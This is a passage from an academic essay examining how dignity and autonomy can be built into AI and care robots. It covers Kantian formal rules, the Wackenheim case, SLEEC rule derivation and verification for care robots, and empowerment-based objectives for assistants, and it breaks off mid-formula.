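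The comparison with human soldiers damages the argument more. A gunner who shells a position twenty kilometres away usually hasn't considered anyone there as an individual. Ulgen cites research and reporting on pilots who operate armed drones from thousands of miles away. These sources describe moral disengagement, fewer inhibitions about killing, and civilian deaths caused by misidentified targets. If dignity requires a considered judgement about each person killed, much of ordinary warfare violates it too. Some people will accept that conclusion, but it gives them no special reason to ban autonomous weapons.

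Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner could at least have refused, and that a court can question him afterwards. This reply moves the objection from the weapon to the people who use it. It seems fair to object that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing whom it will select has arranged for people to die without anyone having to consider them. This objection would have less force against a self-steering weapon that a commander sends against one identified ship.

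The profile and weapons arguments both rest on the objection that nobody has considered the person. A profile is acceptable if a refused claimant can appeal and present further facts, but a soldier killed by a weapon has no such remedy. An opponent of these weapons could rely on that difference without mentioning dignity. The Vatican's note also gives other kinds of reasons, including the risks that these weapons will make war easier to start and set off an arms race.

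### Robots in the care home

Writers on care robots have argued from dignity both for and against them. In a 2014 paper that Stahl discusses, Sharkey imagines an old woman in sheltered housing who has had no visitors for days. A humanoid robot brings her food and encourages her to eat it all. She obeys with a sigh and goes back to stroking a robot seal, telling it that at least it gives her life some meaning.

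Sharkey thinks that robots that help people move about can increase their dignity by giving them more access to other people. Monitoring robots that detect falls can do the same if they allow someone to live independently for longer. She sees the danger in companion robots such as the seal. If they replace human company, they may make the woman in the story look childish to her carers or damage her self-respect.

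Most of these claims concern status dignity. A man who can get to the toilet alone keeps his composure and privacy, and a woman whose carers speak to her like a child loses standing. The claims are compatible, because one home can buy both machines and have both results. Stahl adds that better mobility doesn't need to be justified in terms of dignity, because its value is obvious.

Stahl also considers the worry that a care home might abandon old people to machines and so treat them as objects. This complaint is about intrinsic dignity, and it would hold even if the woman were fond of the robot seal. It is directed at the family and managers who left her alone, so making the seal more appealing would not resolve it.

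Drawing on work by Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, Aizenberg and van den Hoven use the example of lifting a patient out of bed to separate the goal of a task from the value of nurse and patient doing it together. The goal is to move the patient safely to a wheelchair at the right angle and speed, and a robot may do this better than a nurse. But when a nurse does the lifting, it also helps build a relationship in which patients are more honest about their symptoms and more willing to take their medicine. A hospital could have the robot do the lifting and keep the nurse in the room. If it instead uses the robot to cut the nurse's visits, it should expect to lose some of the patient's trust.

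### Kant's ban as a formal rule

A programmer who wants a robot to respect dignity needs a more exact rule than Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) translate that ban into logic in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. Their model of a situation lists the available actions, their consequences and goals, and the people involved. It uses equations to represent which events cause which, and it records whether an action or consequence affects a person positively or negatively. They count one event as causing another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

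An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of treating someone as a means. On the narrower reading, the action brings about some event that affects the person and helps cause the goal. On the wider reading, it is enough that any direct consequence of the action affects the person. The rule is the same for both readings:

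An action is permitted if and only if, for every person *p*, Means(*p*) implies End(*p*).

The readings differ over side effects. If someone diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one, that person's death does not help to save the five. The narrower reading therefore permits the diversion, while the wider reading forbids it because none of the diverter's goals benefits the person who dies.

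In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing her pleased will make Celia happy, which is his only goal. He therefore uses Alice as a means. Because his goal does not affect Alice, he does not treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the gift even though everyone enjoys it. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the rule permits the same gift. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this is demanding. A taxi passenger, for instance, must count the driver's earnings among the goals of the journey.

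The rule captures the fact that Bob was not thinking of Alice at all, which a calculation of benefits would leave out. But the rule depends heavily on the list of goals. Suppose the benefits agency stops payments solely to save money. The stopped payment harms the claimant and produces the saving, so the rule forbids it. If the managers then add "claimants receive the correct amount" to the list, the process passes, although the woman from the bakery waits just as long. The definition does not require the agency to achieve the added goal.

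The rule also permits harmful means when the goal benefits the person harmed. Lindner and Bentzen intend this, since otherwise the rule would forbid amputating Bob's leg to save his life. But it also permits some humiliations. In the hospital corridor, the robot's goal is to get the patient clean. Being clean affects her positively and being exposed affects her negatively, but exposing her is not a goal. By the rule's standard, the robot therefore treats her as an end, and the wash is permitted on both readings.

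Under a further principle, the robot must choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. This does not help her either, because washing her behind a curtain and washing her in the corridor each benefit one person, so the robot may choose freely between them.

Lindner and Bentzen's rule can allow deception for the same reason. If a robot tells a lonely resident that her son is coming so that she will eat, the rule allows the lie because its goal benefits her. The rule condemns a false promise to repay US$100 because the lender loses the money and no goal benefits her. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) instead explains that Kant's false promise is wrong because it deceives the other person into a situation to which they have not consented. A rule based on consent would also prohibit the robot's lie.

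The model may leave out some effects. Lindner and Bentzen count only effects that the agent knows about, so a department that sends letters to old addresses and never checks what happens would seem to use nobody. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticises their method for resting moral judgement on an informal and subjective notion of how actions affect people. For example, a programmer who thinks that only felt harm counts would record no negative effect of the unconscious patient's exposure. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that a person has to build the causal model in advance, and that the robot cannot revise it when circumstances change.

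Lindner and Bentzen call their work a proof of principle and admit that it cannot handle Kant's example of someone who wastes a talent. They show that software can check compliance with one interpretation of the ban once a person has described the situation in moral terms. But recognising that the corridor matters is part of that description, so the programmer has to do it.

### When a person consents to indignity

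In July 1991 a Frenchman with dwarfism, Manuel Wackenheim, began earning his living at "dwarf-tossing" events in discotheques. He wore protective gear, and customers threw him short distances onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of the events. Wackenheim challenged that ban and a similar one in Aix-en-Provence, and won both cases. In 1995 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, overturned both judgments. It held that the events were an affront to human dignity, that respect for dignity was part of public order, and that mayors could ban them even without any particular local problem. The company stopped the events, and Wackenheim lost his work.

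His complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee also appealed to dignity. *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) records his argument that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". The Committee rejected most of his claims on procedural or legal grounds, considered only whether the ban discriminated against him, and found no violation. It held that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that France had shown it to be necessary for public order, which included considerations of dignity. It therefore did not decide whether a person may waive the protection of their own dignity.

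*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a conflict between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency. On most accounts of autonomy, Wackenheim's position was strong. He wanted the work, he defended his choice for years, and nobody reported finding that he had been tricked. Raz might have worried about how few alternatives Wackenheim had, but the ban left him with one fewer. Kant's formula weighs against his position, because it forbids using humanity merely as a means even in one's own person. Lindner and Bentzen's rule would make the answer depend on whether the company counted his wages among its goals, though surely neither side thought the dispute was about that.

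France also argued that it would be shocking to sacrifice respect for the individual to Wackenheim's material interests, to the detriment of the community he belonged to. The point about his community suggests a better argument for the ban. If the events encouraged spectators to see people with dwarfism as things to throw, they could lower the standing of many people who had not agreed to take part. But the Committee's reasoning cites no evidence that the events had this effect. Without such evidence, the authorities protected Wackenheim's dignity by overruling his judgement about his own life, and left him unemployed.

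A care home can face a milder version of this conflict. It might offer a resident a camera in her bathroom so that she can bathe without waiting for a carer. She may prefer the camera, and a manager who refused it in the name of her dignity would override her choice, as the mayor overrode Wackenheim's. But unlike the mayor, the manager also controls her alternatives. If she accepts the camera only because a carer takes two hours to arrive, the home could shorten the wait or install a sensor that detects falls without recording images.

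## Turning the two values into rules a machine can follow

A care home that wants to protect a resident's dignity in the bathroom has to buy a particular device, and someone has to decide what the device will do when she falls. Specification is the process of turning the value into those decisions. The main reason to write down each step is so that people can inspect it and object to it. But a poor judgement made early can go undetected by every later test, because the tests only check whether the machine meets its requirements.

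### From values down to requirements

Van de Poel describes specification as a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Aizenberg and van den Hoven illustrate it with privacy. In one setting, people may interpret privacy as three norms: they consent to any use of their data, the data stay confidential, and they can have the data erased. Consent then becomes a requirement that people opt in before their data are used, and confidentiality becomes a requirement for encryption that lets software process data without decrypting them.

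Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the upper ones, and in another setting these norms might be the wrong interpretation of privacy. Each item exists for the sake of the one above it, whether as a means to it, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible, or the removal of an obstacle. Asking which of these applies is a useful check. The benefits letter that names the disputed entry only as "field 14B" fails this check because it does not help the claimant correct anything.

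Aizenberg and van den Hoven put dignity at the root of their hierarchy and define it by the ways people violate it. The next level, based on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, contains freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. Privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and safety sit below these. Autonomy belongs mainly under freedom, and includes a person's control over how others represent them. The people affected then have to help fill in the details for each setting, through interviews, imagined scenarios and prototypes.

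A hierarchy that links technical requirements to values, with dignity at the root, helps a design team see what it would lose by leaving something out. Suppose a university wants software to advise students on their courses. The software can match courses to a student's grades and specialisation, but a human counsellor also draws out interests the student had not considered and supports them when they are anxious. If no technical requirement can provide that, the team can trace the gap up to the value it affects. Aizenberg and van den Hoven accept that the right decision may then be not to install the system. They leave open who chooses the stakeholders and how to tell whether those stakeholders agree. The hierarchy also gives no way to decide between two values below dignity when they conflict.

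IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, requires an organisation to describe where and how people will use a system, ask stakeholders which values are at stake, rank those values, turn them into requirements, and keep records that link the requirements to the values. It does not specify which values to choose or how well a system must serve them. Conforming to the standard is some evidence of care, but it does not show that the system treats people well.

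### When two values conflict

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) consider a robot that helps people dress at home. If its user asks it to open the bedroom curtains while she is undressed, obeying respects her choice but may let people outside see her. Van de Poel's four strategies for handling conflicting values lead to different designs for the robot.

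A team that optimises assigns weights to choice and privacy and programs the robot to take whichever action scores higher. This requires measuring both values on a common scale, but Townsend and colleagues think people can reasonably judge which value matters more in a particular case even without one. A team that sets thresholds might program the robot never to open the curtains when a person is undressed, and to obey her otherwise.

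Respecifying means asking what privacy requires in this bedroom. If it requires only that nobody outside can see her, there is no conflict at night with the lights off, or perhaps if the room is on a high floor. Townsend and colleagues allow for both possibilities. A team that innovates might put a film on the window that lets in daylight and blocks the view from outside.

The film gives the user both things she cares about, so a team should look for such solutions before trading one value against another. Respecification can achieve the same, but it is easier to abuse, because a team under pressure can redefine a value until the system it has already built satisfies it.

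### How SLEEC rules are made

Townsend and colleagues' method produces SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules express. The method starts from a list of principles. The list begins with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. Townsend and colleagues add other principles, including autonomy, from law, professional codes, religious custom and other sources, and they deliberately leave the list unranked.

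In their scheme, dignity is a norm with different implications under each label. In adult care, it could lead a robot to use a person's preferred title, keep sensitive information confidential, let her make her own tea if she wants to, leave doors open so she can move around, and help her put on religious clothing. These examples are much more specific than the word "dignity", and most people could tell whether a robot had done these things.

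A proxy is something observable that stands in for a principle. For autonomy, Townsend and colleagues use assent or consent, along with the user's ability to give instructions. A capability is something the robot can sense or do. The dressing robot can estimate the user's posture with cameras, detect falls through her smartwatch, and control the curtains. Engineers can't write a usable rule about distress for a robot that can't detect it, so they sometimes have to add a capability to support a rule. Capabilities also create problems. For instance, a motion sensor that uses a camera intrudes on privacy far more than one that uses infrared.

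A rule links a trigger to a response, and a defeater is a stated circumstance in which a different response applies instead. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others are supposed to write the rules together. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues argued that people should do this work, partly because machines were weak at ethical and legal reasoning. Lazar's tests of language models make that reason less convincing now. Townsend and colleagues' other reason still holds, which is that people will want assurance about how a robot behaves before they entrust an elderly parent to it, and they can read a rule in advance.

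### Deriving the curtain rule

The stakeholders first choose autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm as the relevant principles. They then match proxies for these principles to the robot's capabilities. The user's instructions are the proxy for her autonomy, and the robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, so the preliminary rule is that it opens the curtains when she tells it to.

Next they look for situations in which following the rule would damage one of the principles. The robot dresses people, so the user may well be undressed when she asks. The stakeholders decide that privacy matters more than obedience here, so they add a defeater: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. They record that this change is good for privacy and explanation but bad for autonomy and psychological health.

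They then check the new rule in the same way. A refusal might upset the user so badly that it harms her, which the stakeholders consider worse than the loss of privacy. The complete rule becomes:

When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them. If she is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Townsend and colleagues would repeat the check until further changes no longer made anyone more confident in the rule. They do not expect any list of defeaters to be complete.

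The derivation is clear enough that a reader can see where to disagree with it. The privacy at stake is the user's own, so if she knows that the neighbours can see in and wants the daylight anyway, she has already decided how much privacy she wants. Under the rule, she can get the curtains open by becoming highly distressed, but not by calmly giving a good reason. This is a strange way to respect her autonomy, and it may teach her to shout to get what she wants.

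The fault lies in the judgement that privacy outweighed the user's instruction, which treated privacy as something to protect against her wishes, and not in the notation. Another rule has the dressing robot choose clothes by culture and gender "unless the user advises otherwise", and the curtain rule could include a similar exception. The robot could tell her that people may see her, and ask whether to open the curtains anyway.

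### What "unless" means

Software needs a more exact version of the rule. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate it into classical logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that she is dressed, and *h* that she is highly distressed. Let *o* be a duty to open the curtains, *n* a duty not to open them, and *s* a duty to say why. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes three statements that must all hold:

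- *a* ∧ *d* → *o*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*

If the robot's sensors detect that the user has asked it to open the curtains, is undressed and is not highly distressed, standard logic software can deduce that the robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why. In the worst case, this reasoning becomes very slow as the number of rules grows, but the rule sets researchers have written so far are small.

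The translation depends on the meaning of "unless". Troquard and colleagues follow the logician W. V. Quine and read it as "if not", so "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. Many people would also take it to mean that she stays away if she is in Rome. Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence only suggests this, because a speaker could add, without contradiction, that Ana may still join remotely from Rome. A rule therefore needs an "in which case" clause to specify what happens when the exception applies. A designer who writes "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" and stops there has not forbidden the robot to open them when the user is undressed.

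Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue that "unless" still causes logical problems when a rule has several exceptions, and replace it with "if", "then" and "else". In their version, if the user is dressed, then the robot opens the curtains; else if she is not highly distressed, it leaves them closed; else it opens them. This rule is easier to program, but it no longer includes the explanation to the user, although nobody argued for removing it.

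Researchers also differ over when a later exception applies. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) contains a rule for a robot that supervises exercise for people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. When the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

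Suppose a patient finishes every repetition but hurts a shoulder in the process. De Sanctis and colleagues follow the 2024 translation, in which an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. The patient did enough repetitions, so the injury does not count as an exception and the robot shows the next exercise. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, word the rule to let a single true exception displace the basic response, so the robot would call the nurse.

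De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order deliberately, so that the robot encourages a patient who has only lost motivation before it interrupts the session. They leave severe physical problems to other parts of the robot's software. This is a fair reason to encourage someone who stops early, but it doesn't justify offering another exercise to someone who has finished and is in pain.

The curtain rule does not show this difference, because on either reading the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed and highly distressed. The difference does appear in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), where the robot warns a distressed user before opening the curtains. According to the paper's prose, the last true exception determines what the robot does, so a distressed user who is fully dressed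 would get the warning. She would not get it under the paper's formula, which requires the earlier exceptions to hold as well.

### A fall, a refusal and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues apply SLEEC rules to a robot that supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. An Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define its tasks, which include assisting with a pasta dish and calling for help in an emergency. Three of its rules are:

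- R1: When it is mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- R2: When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

R2 and R3 can clash. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help at once, which bans calls until minute *B*. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *t*, R2 requires a call by minute *t* + 2. The robot can obey both rules by waiting, as long as the ban ends before that deadline. It cannot obey both if

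*t* + 2 ≤ *B*.

*B* is four minutes in the paper's table of rules but three in its discussion of the clash, where the proposed fix is to cut the ban to one minute. If *B* is 4, the rules clash when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If *B* is 3, they clash only within one minute. According to the discussion, an alarm within three minutes causes a clash, but by this calculation that would need a five-minute ban. A one-minute ban does remove the clash, since *t* + 2 is always at least 2.

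Rules can be consistent and still produce a bad result. If the ban lasts four minutes and the smoke alarm sounds two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot can satisfy both rules by waiting another minute and a half before it reports a fire. A better repair would let the smoke alarm override the ban. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm higher priority when they describe how the finished robot would work. With that priority, the rules don't conflict however long the ban lasts, so it didn't need to be shortened.

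R3 has a worse fault, because it forbids the robot to call for help for an unconscious person, who needs help most but cannot assent. The robot records assent only as yes or no, and "no" covers both refusal and silence. Calinescu and colleagues found the fault with a tool that checks a whole set of rules against what the system must remain able to do. For the tool to catch it, people first had to state that the robot must be able to summon help for someone who does not respond. Only comparing pairs of rules for contradictions would have missed the problem, because R3 does not contradict any other rule.

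Their repaired rule, R3′, adds a condition and includes the shorter ban:

When someone is on the floor, the machine must call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call within 1 minute.

To follow it, the robot needs a new capability. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use its sensors to check for a response.

| Person on the floor | Original R3 | Repaired R3′ |
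|---|---|---|
| Accepts help | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Says no | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Is awake but cannot speak | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute, if the robot detects a response |

The repair improves on the original rule because it could save an unconscious person's life, but it also weakens an explicit refusal. A woman might slip, bruise her hip and tell the robot not to call anyone because the last ambulance crew took her to hospital for two nights. Her refusal would bind the robot for only one minute. After that, R3′ neither requires nor forbids a call, so some other part of the software decides. Calinescu and colleagues themselves observe that consent usually needs renewing only after days or weeks.

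She may have hit her head, her condition may get worse, and the robot's users have cognitive impairments that could affect their judgement. These are reasons to ask her again rather than to let her refusal expire. The rule could forbid a call for as long as she responds and refuses, require the robot to repeat the question every few minutes, and make an exception for fire. This would protect her refusal better than R3′ and still get help for anyone who later loses consciousness. It would fail someone whose stroke has left them awake but unable to speak, unless the robot treated an unclear answer as a reason to fetch a person.

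A correction to a rule can also get lost when the rule is turned into software. Calinescu and colleagues say that the safeguard enforcing R3′ would block the call unless the person assents, with an exception for higher-priority events such as a smoke alarm. They do not mention whether the person is responsive, so software built from that description would again block the call for a user lying unconscious on the floor.

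### What researchers have built and tested

Checking a design against rules can reveal faults before a robot enters anyone's home. In one of Calinescu and colleagues' examples, the design let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. Software checked a model of this design against R3 and produced a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five minutes pass before the robot has abandoned the task and obtained the user's assent. A tester might not have thought to try that combination.

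De Sanctis and colleagues built software that enforces nine SLEEC rules while a robot is running. It monitors the situation, determines which duty applies, and overrides the robot's planned actions. In 750 simulated cases with random combinations of conditions, the software selected the expected duty every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. With much larger artificial rule sets, the time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. They also tested one rule on a real humanoid robot, in a version that did not yet implement time limits.

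These results are good evidence that software can apply such rules quickly and exactly. They are no evidence that a robot can recognise pain or tiredness, because the test program supplied those facts. They also don't show that the rules are good, because the researchers worked out the expected duties from the same rules. A robot that showed another exercise to the patient with the sore shoulder would therefore have passed.

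To assess the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, but no patients or nurses. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's medical data without consent. Two of the experts thought this protected autonomy, while another thought it only reflected a legal requirement. The researchers agreed with that expert and listed the clause under privacy and explanation. If specialists cannot agree on whether a consent clause serves autonomy, the number of rules labelled "autonomy" is a poor measure of how well a robot respects it.

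The labels are more useful for recording what patients lose. When a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet, and the researchers mark this as a loss of both autonomy and dignity. A patient who wants something outside the diet plan gets the planned meal and an explanation, but if the patient is "particularly distressed", the robot brings a different approved food. As with the curtains, a patient who is upset gets something that a patient who asks calmly may not.

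Distress is also hard to define. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. They first apply it to being dressed. The user gives each type of garment a score and sets her own threshold, which is 0.8 in their example. A T-shirt at 0.4 and trousers at 0.5 add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed. A T-shirt and socks, at 0.4 and 0.1, fall short.

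For distress, their system takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each fuzzy rule connects a combination of readings to low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The system then calculates an average,

*D* = Σ *wᵢDᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *Dᵢ* is the value that rule *i* gives and *wᵢ* is how well the user's readings fit that rule. If the readings fit a medium rule with weight 0.55 and a high rule with weight 0.45, the result is 0.635. That is also the score in Assadi and Inverardi's example, and since it is above their threshold of 0.6, the robot opens the curtains.

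They report only this worked example, not a trial with users. Letting the user decide what counts as dressed improves the rule because it takes her judgement into account. The distress score leaves her judgement out. The system might open the curtains because she has a fever, but keep them closed when she is furious and her pulse is steady. The calculation also ends in a yes or a no, so a slightly higher threshold would have reversed the decision in their example.

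In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) studied a network of sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. Their software turned the system's goals into SLEEC rules and found that two rules conflict when a patient withdraws consent to full tracking while outdoors, because one requires the tracking to stop and the other requires it to continue.

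Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. They agreed that the system should anonymize the data and change how it transmits them, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

This example of respecification shows how the strategy can go wrong. The group treated the withdrawal of consent as a concern about being identified. That may be true of some patients, but others may not want anyone to track their walks at all. No patient took part in the meeting, so nobody could say which concern applied. Although the software had correctly found the conflict, the group put a technical constraint ahead of the patient's decision, and the patient had no chance to question that constraint.

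### Assent as a stand-in for autonomy

The most serious weakness of these rules is that their main proxy for autonomy, consent or assent, captures little of it. Consent normally means an informed decision by someone able to make it, while assent may be only a "yes" from someone whose ability to decide is in doubt. A robot can record either as a single true or false value, but that value omits facts that philosophers' accounts of autonomy depend on.

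A resident who lets a robot wash her only because a carer would take two hours to arrive has agreed, but without the adequate options that Raz requires. A robot could also phrase its question so that a lonely person is reluctant to say no, and her answer would then show very little about what she values. Even a free and thoughtful answer covers only what the robot asked. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the robot asks a woman on the floor whether to call emergency support, but she might have preferred it to ring her daughter.

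Townsend and colleagues anticipate this criticism. They say their rules give practical form only to "certain key features" of a moral principle and are not meant to reduce the principle to a few encoded rules. A set of privacy rules, for example, need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

This argument is convincing as a defence of writing rules. A robot that stops when the user says stop is better than one that doesn't, even if stopping is only a small part of respecting her. Every requirement is narrower than the value it serves, so the same complaint would count against fire regulations. A stated proxy also gives critics something to examine. The fault in R3 was visible because someone had written down that a missing "yes" would count as a refusal.

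The defence works only if someone else looks after the features that the rules leave out. If a care home cuts its staff because the robot has passed its checks, it can no longer rely on carers to notice that a resident agrees to everything for fear of being a nuisance. Calinescu and colleagues aim for agents that are "demonstrably aligned with human norms and values", but a proof that a robot obeys R3′ demonstrates much less than that. In the case of the woman who refused help, it shows only that the robot will wait one minute. To their credit, they count cancelling a project as a good outcome if its team cannot satisfy the rules, but a team can easily satisfy a rule that requires little.

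In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot whose user refuses medicine, so respecting her autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. What the robot should do depends partly on whether the medicine is critical. They stress that people make the moral choice beforehand and the robot only carries it out. To make the choice fairer, they suggest that the people who write the rules imagine not knowing their own place in society, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. This might lead a manager to consider what it is like to be the patient, but the manager would still be guessing at the patient's wishes even though the patient could be asked.

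One improvement would be to let the people a system affects supply some of the conditions in its rules. Troquard and colleagues describe an office that calls visitors by number. Visitors can record in advance whether they would give up their turn to someone with a particular disability, and disabled visitors can record whether they would accept. The system swaps two people only if both have agreed. Assadi and Inverardi's clothing threshold similarly relies on the user.

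The woman who fell could likewise record, on a day when she is well, whom the robot should ring first and how long it should accept her "no". Her recorded answer would still be a proxy, but a better one than an answer she gives from the floor in pain, because she would have had time to think and to talk it over with her daughter. She would also need an easy way to change the record, since her wishes may change.

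## Measuring what a person can still achieve

The woman who fell can record some of her wishes in advance, but she can't foresee every situation in which a robot will have to act. Some researchers propose that a machine should support people's autonomy without knowing what they want, by trying to keep as many outcomes as possible within their reach, whichever they later choose. To do that, the machine needs a measure of a person's agency, a number that rises when she can achieve more and falls when she can achieve less. This number doesn't measure whether her values are authentic.

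### Empowerment

The best-known candidate is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a single quantity that could explain why sugar is good for a bacterium, high rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Their answer was that each gives its owner more options. They measured these options with channel capacity, a concept from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that the sound at one end can carry about the words at the other. Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world as a line of this kind, running from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

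*E*(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S′*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* is an action or series of actions, and *S′* is the situation afterwards. The mutual information, I(*A*; *S′*), is the number of bits by which seeing the result reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action. The maximum is taken over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

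If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A person with eight buttons that do eight different things has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons open the same door, they count as one. If every button leads to the same results with the same probabilities, the person has 0 bits, however many buttons there are.

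Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, explain the measure's appeal using the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment measures what someone could do, so an owner who never drinks wine has as much empowerment as one who does. In this respect it resembles Raz's idea that autonomy requires an adequate range of options.

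Unlike Raz, Klyubin and his co-authors did not ask whether the options were worth having. They describe an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. This ability adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

### From a measure to an objective

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned empowerment into a goal for assistants. They trained an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, and added the human's empowerment to that reward:

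*R* = *R*ₒ + *c* × *E*(human)

*R*ₒ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets the weight given to empowerment. Du and colleagues imagine a person in a corridor full of heavy objects, where a robot could either carry the person to the other end or clear a path. They want the robot to clear the path, and they write that their objective preserves the person's autonomy.

One test of the empowerment method placed a simulated person in the middle of a grid, with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person was trying to reach. For comparison, another version of the assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements. When it had two candidate goals and one was right, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when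 every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person stood beside it and gave no further clues. The empowerment version succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

This is good evidence that an assistant can help without guessing the person's goal, and that a wrong guess can be worse than none. But any free square in the grid could be the goal, so being able to reach more squares also meant being able to reach more goals. In most homes and offices, though, many of the things a person can change don't interest her.

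*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a way to estimate a similar quantity in more complicated settings, including the cooperative game Overcooked. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) then applied the idea to a language model that helps programmers. The assistant learns to complete code only while another model can readily predict the next stretch, and to stop where the programmer seems to have a decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

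The method assumes that predictable text contains little of the programmer's own choice, and does not calculate what the programmer can achieve. That assumption is reasonable for routine code but would be risky in a benefits office. If a caseworker refuses nine out of ten claims of a certain kind, her next refusal is easy to predict, but she should still make that decision herself.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

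Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that channel capacity has no clear connection to attaining goals. Their alternative is inspired by the economist Amartya Sen, who argued for judging people's welfare by what they are able to do and be.

They define a goal as a set of possible states of the world in which the person would have what she wants. For each goal *g*, they ask how likely she would be to reach it if she tried, and reduce the answer for delay. The result, *C*, has three cases:

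- If the goal already holds, *C* = 1.
- If events have ended without it, *C* = 0.
- Otherwise, *C* = *γ* × the expected value of *C* one step later, where *γ* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose each step is a week and *γ* is 0.95. A claimant who is certain to receive her rent money in one week has a *C* of 0.95 for that goal. If she is certain to receive it in six weeks, *C* is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. That is slightly lower than the 0.76 she would have with an 80% chance of receiving it in one week. The six-week wait of the woman from the bakery would therefore lower her *C*, even though the agency paid her in the end.

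Individual power combines the values of *C* for all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*, with *ζ* greater than 1

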